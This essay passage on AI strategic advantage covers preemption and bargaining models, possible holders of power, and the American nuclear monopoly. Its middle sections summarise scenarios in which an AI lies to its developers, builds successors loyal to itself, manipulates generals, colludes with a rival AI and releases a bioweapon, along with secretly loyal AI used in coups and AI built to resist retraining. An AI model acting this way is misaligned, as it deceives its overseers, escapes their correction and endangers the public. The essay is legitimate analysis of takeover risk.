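*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff and reaches a gloomier result. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from striking whether or not it succeeds. If *π* is a half and *I* is 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 120 to 1,020, so more destructive weapons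 make leaders more cautious. In the model of the AI race, a worse catastrophe gives a state no extra reason to wait, because its rival carries on anyway and waiting doesn't reduce the risk.

This seems too pessimistic even for a state that waits alone. If two projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent, and stopping one project would cut that to 10 percent. But the model does show that Katzke and Futerman need both sides to hold back at once. In their own example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance and a loss of control equally bad, so it goes ahead.

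China's position in 2026 may be closest to the third way out. Its models are close enough behind that it can hope to win, or at least keep copying. It would probably be seriously tempted to attack only if the gap started to widen quickly.

### Sharing the future before anyone has won it

A rival that doesn't want to fight could offer to divide the winnings in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources now. Whoever gains the advantage will control 10,000, and the other will be left with 1.

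Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to either country. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four such increases, so an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or 1 is worth two of them, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting the total would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times that amount. In general, a country with a chance *p* of winning should accept any guaranteed amount above 10 to the power of 4*p*.

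| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The last column shows how much both sides gain by agreeing, and this gain shrinks as the winner becomes clear. Once the leader is certain to win, it no longer needs insurance against losing, and the follower has nothing to offer it.

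Both sides also do better by signing early. If the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90 percent for one side or the other, the amount left over will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side it helps. A leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the follower could offer it a larger share to sign now, and both would be better off than if they waited.

Whether rivals would bargain depends on how much each government dislikes risk. If 10,000 units of resources were at stake, a deal might give each of two rivals half. A country that valued the last unit as much as the first would value an even chance of winning everything at about 5,000 units, the same as the deal, so its only reason to accept would be to avoid a war. National leaders who already have enough to live on would probably prefer a guaranteed half of a vast fortune to a gamble on all of it, but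 an ideological movement that wants to remake the whole universe might not.

Confidence can also prevent a deal. If each country thinks it has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning, each will demand more than half. Below that level, an even split can satisfy both, even if they disagree about the odds. On these assumptions, an American government that put its chances at 90 percent because of its compute would still do better with a guaranteed half.

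### Whether the winner would keep its word

A treaty is worthless to the follower if the winner can break it. States usually keep agreements because they fear sanctions or need others to trust them later, and a country that could dominate the world would have little reason to care about either. Patell and Guest find that most of the usual ways to make a promise believable fail here. An aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one does, so it would accept any upfront loss to look peaceful. It could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but they would have to be worth more to it than dominating the world.

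Intentions can change as well. The president who signs may mean every word, and the one in office when the advantage arrives may not.

A deal therefore has to restrict the winner before it wins. Forethought suggests that both countries could grow in step, with each retaliating against small violations so that neither gets far enough ahead to break away. They could also limit the first agreement to about twenty years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty. But both might then race to be stronger when the talks reopened. More ambitiously, they could jointly build a military force, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce the terms against either of them.

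Patell and Guest consider a similar but one-sided arrangement, in which American AI systems would refuse to help destroy another country's independence. China would have to verify that every known system would refuse, that no secret systems existed, and that each generation of systems would pass the refusal on to the next. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Even a well-behaved AI might invent something for ordinary purposes that soldiers could later use without its help.

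Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods could work, but accepts that they may seem too strange for the people in charge to trust. The weakest point is probably secrecy, because a treaty that limits data centres would not restrict a discovery that fits on a laptop.

However, the leader may not need to offer a perfect guarantee to avoid an attack. Suppose China thinks the United States has a 40 percent chance of gaining the advantage, and a 50 percent chance of using it against China if it does. China then faces a 20 percent chance of domination, which is below the level at which the follower in the first table turns to sabotage. Patell and Guest find this encouraging because modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. But reassurance from a leader who is lying would work just as well, and China would be exposed if the reassurance proved false.

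### What the approach would leave undecided

If the threat of sabotage keeps working, nobody gains a decisive advantage, so its arrival can't be the turning point. The important decisions would be made by the people who keep data centres vulnerable to attack and open to inspectors. They would have to keep making those decisions, because a single year of neglect might let someone gain the advantage. If deterrence failed, the turning point could still come before the advantage, because a war over data centres might shape the century more than the AI inside them.

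A deal with working enforcement would make the negotiations the decisive moment. One country might still become far stronger than the other, but it would then be carrying out a division that both had agreed to before either knew which of them would need it. This is the best case for the buyers' side, although chips would matter mainly as bargaining power. A deal without enforcement would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would persuade the follower to wait and then leave the holder of the advantage free to choose.

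Surprise also favours the officials. The imaginary state that discovered in one week how to disarm its rivals gave them nothing to photograph and no time to negotiate. Rivals are most likely to act in time against an advantage that takes years of visible building, such as thousands of interceptors or an economy that outgrows the world, and least likely to stop one that comes from a single discovery by an unreleased model.

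## How much choice the holder would have left

If rivals failed to stop the state that had learned how to disarm them, its officials would have a decisive strategic advantage and would have to decide what to do with it. Their residual choice is the range of materially different outcomes they could still bring about. The argument that the arrival of this advantage is the turning point assumes that the range is wide. The buyers' supporters can accept that the officials would be extremely powerful and still doubt that they would have much left to decide.

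### Four decisions

The holder would have to decide whether to use the advantage, whom to use it against, what to build with it and whether to give the power back. A government might disarm only one hostile neighbour. Or it might disarm every other country, spend ten years building a world parliament, and hand its own weapons to that parliament.

A decision to hold back lasts only if every later leader also makes it, because any one of them could launch a strike. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the leaders will use the advantage, they have about a 36 percent chance of going fifty years without using it. A holder that wants its restraint to last therefore has to share the advantage, give it up or let its rivals catch up.

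Giving power back is hard because the people who receive it can use it against those who gave it up. AI 2027 raises this problem for the committee that controls its obedient superintelligence. Some members may have broken the law while gaining power, and superintelligent investigators working for someone else could find out. Members who abused their power would have even more reason to keep it.

### What other people may have decided already

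The holder's AI systems would carry out its decisions, so the people who trained those systems may have limited what the holder can do. OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, writes goals and rules for its AI in a document called the Spec. It trains its systems to follow the Spec but can't check whether the training worked. The Spec is vague about whose orders count, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. By November 2027, several people close to the project have noticed that whoever controls an army of superintelligences could control the world. The Spec's few lines about the chain of command may therefore help determine who governs.

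Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to take over a country, gives the example of armed forces that hurry to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never make clear which comes first. In some situations the robots will therefore obey illegal orders from the head of state, although nobody intended them to.

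Clearer rules could restrain the holder until someone retrained the systems. Developers could train military robots to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. But a chief executive whose AI systems obey the law could order them to make their successors secretly loyal to him. That order would probably be legal, according to AI 2027, so training would restrain him much better if it also taught the systems to refuse it.

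Someone also has to be in command when the advantage arrives, and a president and a chief executive could each have respectable reasons to take control first. The president could argue that nobody elected the chief executive, while the chief executive could fear that the president was about to demand personal loyalty from the AI systems. The winner might have very different aims from the loser.

Laws and public opinion work partly by making some plans hard to hide. In the scenario, the committee lets both major American parties use its AI for campaign advice in 2028. It does this partly because some members have high principles, and partly because it expects Congress, the courts and voters to react badly if it picked the next president. Any member could reveal such a plan. The risk of exposure deters the committee because Congress and the courts still have some power of their own.

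The holder's choices would also depend on how long it expected to stay ahead. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American decisions about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation after 1945 depended on how long people expected the country's atomic monopoly to last. Such estimates may be wrong. A government that expected to be ahead for ten years might put off a difficult negotiation for five years, but its rival might catch up in four.

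### A misaligned AI

In AI 2027's worse ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it has been lying. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American generals to give it a much larger role in the armed forces, with fewer people in control. The next year, under a treaty, the United States and China replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from those their developers meant to give them. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases the bioweapon.

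People keep making seemingly important decisions almost until the end. Generals approve the new weapons, diplomats negotiate the treaty, and governments give up land for robot factories. The generals could perhaps still have changed the outcome in 2028, but by 2030 a government that refused to give up its land would probably only have made Consensus-1 attack sooner. Human choice therefore shrinks over two or three years, and hardly any remains when the AI openly uses its advantage.

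This is the strongest example for the buyers' supporters, because people lose control before the holder acts. But the last clear chance to prevent that comes late. The better ending begins when the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and two changed votes would have given a majority for carrying on. The vote comes only about half a year before superintelligence, long after OpenBrain has bought its chips.

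The AI can rearrange the whole solar system, but its training has left it with a jumble of goals, such as doing impressive research, gathering resources and protecting its own power. Those goals always made it likely to use its advantage against anyone in its way and never give it back. Training doesn't settle everything, though, because the American system has to compromise with a Chinese one that wants something slightly different. If China had been much further behind, the compromise might have been unnecessary.

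### A small group with obedient AI

Loyal AI could replace a dictator's soldiers, and Forethought's report argues that it could also replace officials, workers and the allies who helped the dictator take power. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could choose among more futures than any past ruler.

The report describes three ways in which this could become possible:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly obey one leader, as military robots might obey a president.
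- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve one person, and they pass this loyalty on to the systems they design.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people can use AI for weapons research, hacking or political strategy that is far better than anyone else's.

They can also work together. In one of the report's stories, the US government puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build secret loyalty into every later system. The armed forces test these systems, find nothing and deploy them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state.

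Reeves would then have an enormous range of options, but we could infer a lot about which he would choose from how he got them. Suppose that of a hundred possible leaders, 50 would eventually share power and 50 would keep it. If 2 of the sharers and 18 of the keepers were willing to stage a coup, only one coup leader in ten would share power. As soon as the coup succeeded, an observer could predict fairly well that Reeves would keep power, even though nothing external would prevent him from calling an election.

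The committee in AI 2027 gets its power more or less legally, so its choice is harder to predict. In November 2027, the president persuades the heads of the other leading AI companies to merge their projects with OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. Some of the people in charge think about seizing power, but some have moral objections and others worry that their allies or the AI systems would betray them. The newest system also reasons in plain English, so a secret loyalty would be hard to keep from the safety team.

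The new committee of executives and government officials then makes rules for itself. The full committee has to approve any change to the Spec, the AI systems must not help anyone alter their successors' goals without approval, and every member can read everyone's conversations with the most powerful models. When superintelligence arrives five months later, in April 2028, a member who asks it for help plotting against the others can't hide the request from them.

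AI 2027 argues that the committee can't both control the AI and leave democracy alone forever. Voters would eventually realize how much power the committee had and demand it back, and the committee would have to surrender it or end democracy. An honest member might warn Congress, which could do little against a united committee but much more against a divided one. A ruthless member might instead ask the AI for a plan to take control that would almost certainly succeed without bloodshed. The scenario doesn't say who wins, but it expects the members to fight this out in 2028 and know the result by 2030, even if the public doesn't.

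The story supports the officials' side on who decides, since about a dozen people determine whether a democracy survives. But the outcome depends heavily on rules they adopt before superintelligence exists. A historian of this imaginary world might reasonably call November 2027 the critical month.

The leaders also give away some of their choice. In February 2028 they ask their AI for advice, and it offers three strategies: keep the AI contained and let China overtake them, race to crush China, or make a deal. The president chooses to race. By July, the American and Chinese systems have negotiated a deal anyway, and Washington accepts it. Both countries will move to chips that can run only a new AI, which must enforce the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. A future president who wanted to leave the treaty might have to overcome resistance from the AI running on the country's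 own computers.

AI 2027 is a story, so it isn't evidence of how often real committees would behave well. It describes itself as a forecast and says that its better ending makes optimistic assumptions about controlling AI. The scenario also assumes that one company is far ahead of its American rivals. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) rewrites it with two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were close together at the start of 2026. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in November makes that version look more realistic. If it is, a small group in one company would have to deal with two or three similar groups before it could choose anything for the world.

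A group that relied on AI to seize power might also be wrong about who was in control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI were secretly misaligned, the coup would put it in control of the country. Humans could therefore already have lost their ability to choose in the scenario where they seem to have the most choice.

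Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that a chief executive with perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the country, and he called the attempt to build them that way "a power grab". He ranks concentration of power second among the problems of superintelligence, after loss of control and ahead of a third world war.

### A government under working institutions

A president who still answered to courts, a legislature and voters would have a real but narrower choice. Congress could refuse to pay for some uses of the advantage, and if a strike needed months of preparation, officials who objected would have many chances to resign or talk to newspapers.

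These limits would protect a country's own voters much better than people abroad. If a US president loses an election, the law requires the president to leave office, and the winner takes over the advantage. American voters would therefore get power back on a fixed date. Nothing similar would oblige the United States to give power to people in Brazil or China, who can't vote in American elections, so it could remain a democracy at home while dominating every other country.

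Public opinion doesn't always favour restraint either. When Gallup asked Americans in August 1945 about the atomic bombing of Japan, 85 percent approved. A frightened or angry public might push a reluctant government into using its advantage.

Working institutions also need time. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Rodriguez and Cox list spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the transition reversible among the plan's aims. Americans elect a House of Representatives five times in a decade and a president at least twice, but they might hold neither election during a one-year transition.

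Forethought's report suggests how a government could keep its institutions working once it had very capable AI. It could buy military AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI wouldn't affect every weapon, and make sure no single person commanded enough military AI to stage a coup. The report accepts that a powerful leader might remove some of these protections, but others, such as contract terms enforced by the technology, would be harder for one person to remove. A leader who never saw an easy opportunity might also never think seriously about a coup. Any government that wanted these protections would need to set them up before AI could help with a coup.

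The table compares the three holders, assuming that the small group's AI really is obedient.

| Decision | Misaligned AI | Small group | Government under working institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the advantage | Follows from its goals | Open | Open, but others can object |
| Against whom | Anyone in its way | Rivals at home and abroad | Mostly foreign rivals |
| What to build | Whatever serves its goals | Whatever the group wants | What laws and budgets allow |
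| Whether to give power back | Almost certainly not | Open | Required at home, optional abroad |

How much is still undecided when the advantage arrives therefore depends on which kind of holder is likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a misaligned AI gains the advantage, a 30 percent chance that a small group does and a 50 percent chance that a government under working institutions does. Suppose also that the chance of the leading country still having free elections twenty years later is 0 percent if the AI gains it, 50 percent if the small group does and 90 percent if the government does. The overall chance of free elections is then 60 percent.

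A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. Before we know what kind of holder there will be, this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Once we know, the average uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.12. On these invented numbers, learning the kind of holder removes half of the uncertainty, and the other half depends on what happens afterwards. If the small group had a 60 percent chance of becoming the holder and the others had 20 percent each, about two-thirds of the uncertainty would remain after we learned the kind of holder.

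### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, held by a government with working institutions from August 1945 to August 1949.

The United States had surprisingly few bombs in those years. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

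| Year | Official stockpile | Gartner's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these numbers exaggerate what the air force could have used at short notice. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile that year. The armed forces thought they needed about 400 bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, and by either count they didn't have that many until after 1950.

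The Soviet Union had a much larger army than the United States. According to *Sword and Shield*, Stalin cut it from 12 million soldiers in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, but the United States had only about 1.5 million by then. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of western Europe in a war, however much damage American bombers did to Soviet cities.

### The offer to give up the bomb

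The United States offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and its inspectors could look for violations in any country. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

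Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

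The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan couldn't work without Soviet cooperation.

The plan faced other obstacles besides the order of its steps. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb project a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin feared American pressure and answered it with "tenacity and steadfastness", because a compromise might look weak and invite more demands. The rule against vetoes made the plan even less attractive to him. Dean Acheson had overseen an earlier American proposal without this rule and had argued against adding it.

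A different offer might have done better. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had urged Truman to approach Moscow directly, before distrust over the bomb grew. Truman's cabinet was divided over the idea. Given Stalin's crash programme, Stimson's approach may well have failed too, but Truman could have chosen it over Baruch's plan even with the wartime factories in place.

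The failure also suggests that a holder willing to give power back still needs someone to accept it, on terms both sides trust. Unlike the Americans of 1946, a holder that could dominate the world could impose its terms, but people who had to accept them might not feel that they had received any power.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured an early attack. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, which would have turned Baruch's offer into an ultimatum.

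The idea of preventive war was widespread in the armed forces, according to the historian Gentile, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans took pride in never striking first. Two officials spoke openly in 1950, after the first Soviet test. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, gave a speech in favour of starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned it. The air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

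Astral Codex Ten describes the American nuclear monopoly as a decisive strategic advantage and presents the logic of using it as sound, although only "psychos" would have done so. On this account, the United States could have attacked in 1947 and automatically won. But it had only about 13 bombs that year. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway finds that neither side's planners in those years thought the bomb could win a world war by itself. In their war plan of December 1949, American planners expected to lose most of western Europe, bomb from Britain, and fight their way back onto the continent from North Africa, much as in the Second World War.

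The monopoly therefore probably wasn't a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It didn't even give the United States its way in Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July as a warning, but nobody had modified them to carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted until the following May.

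A reasonable counterargument is that the United States might have kept its monopoly in 1947 without occupying Moscow, by building bombs much faster and destroying Soviet atomic plants whenever they appeared. The stockpile grew from 13 to 170 bombs in two years once production picked up, so an earlier effort could have produced a much more dangerous force. But the Americans would have had to find the plants and survive a long war in Europe. American intelligence also expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so a president who trusted the forecast would have started too late.

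### Why the United States held back

One explanation for American restraint is that an attack probably wouldn't have worked. This explains 1946 and 1947 very well, when the United States had hardly any bombs, but the early 1950s less well. By 1953 the official American stockpile was 1,169 weapons, while the Soviet arsenal had started slowly, with only enough plutonium for a third bomb at the end of 1949. The United States was probably far better able to destroy the Soviet Union four years after its nuclear monopoly ended than at any time during it.

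Another explanation is that American leaders thought using the bomb would be wrong. Truman always defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but according to Holloway he didn't want to use the weapon again. A 1946 law put the bombs under a civilian commission, and Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces in July 1948, during the Berlin crisis. *Containing the Atom* argues that officials such as Paul Nitze deliberately built a tradition of not using nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1950. This may overstate how deliberate they were, since in September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper stating that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons "promptly and effectively" if its security required it.

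Both explanations appear in NSC 68, an American strategy review of April 1950. It rejected preventive war partly because an atomic attack alone wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It's hard to tell from such a document which reason mattered more, because officials who think an attack would fail have little to lose by also calling it immoral.

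The Korean War separates the reasons a little better, since the United States had hundreds of bombs and was fighting an enemy that had none. U.S. studies found few good targets in Korea. Bombing China could have widened the war, and the allies strongly opposed it. Truman never seriously considered using the bomb there. Eisenhower was more willing. He complained in 1953 that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, but he didn't use them either.

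Eisenhower's complaint supports both sides of the dispute about AI. Truman had a choice, and by not using the bomb again he helped create a custom that narrowed Eisenhower's. A holder's restraint in its first few years could similarly become one of the conditions that limit later leaders. But a leader who disliked this restraint and had fewer practical reasons to respect it could abandon it.

### What each side can take from the case

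Wartime science and industry settled who had the nuclear monopoly. Germany decided in 1942 not to seriously pursue a bomb, Britain set aside its own project and joined the American one in 1943, and the Soviet project stayed small until August 1945. Nothing Truman did after Hiroshima could have changed who got the bomb first. This is a good example for the buyers' supporters, who can add that slow production left Truman with few military options in 1947.

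It settled much less about what the United States would do. Over the next four years, officials argued about whether to approach Stalin, what to offer at the United Nations, who should have custody of the bombs, and whether to threaten anyone with them. Truman could have made a different offer in 1946 or built bombs faster. The officials' supporters can fairly say that the people who built the factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge hadn't made these decisions for him.

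The case supports separating the questions more than it supports preferring either period. A quick victory over the Soviet Union, the most tempting option, was probably never available. The permissive condition described earlier was therefore mostly missing, and Truman's restraint is weak evidence of what a holder would do if victory were quick and certain.

One case also can't support a confident forecast. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before working out the odds. If we decide that the United States was never really a holder, there are no cases, and the rule gives the next holder a one in two chance of holding back. If we count the United States during its monopoly as a holder that held back, the chance rises only to two in three.

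*Rethinking the Bomb (2019)* also cautions that nuclear decisions are hard to explain even with decades of documents, and that their high moral stakes make it difficult to separate scholarship about them from advocacy. Writers have a reason to emphasise Truman's conscience if they want rivals to trust the United States, or his empty stockpile if they expect any holder to attack.

The United States in 1945 was also an unusual holder. It was a democracy that had just won a war, its people wanted their soldiers home, and one man was president throughout the monopoly. The bomb was so crude that using it meant killing tens of thousands of people in a city. A dictator, a company executive or an AI system with a subtler weapon might not have found any of Truman's reasons persuasive.
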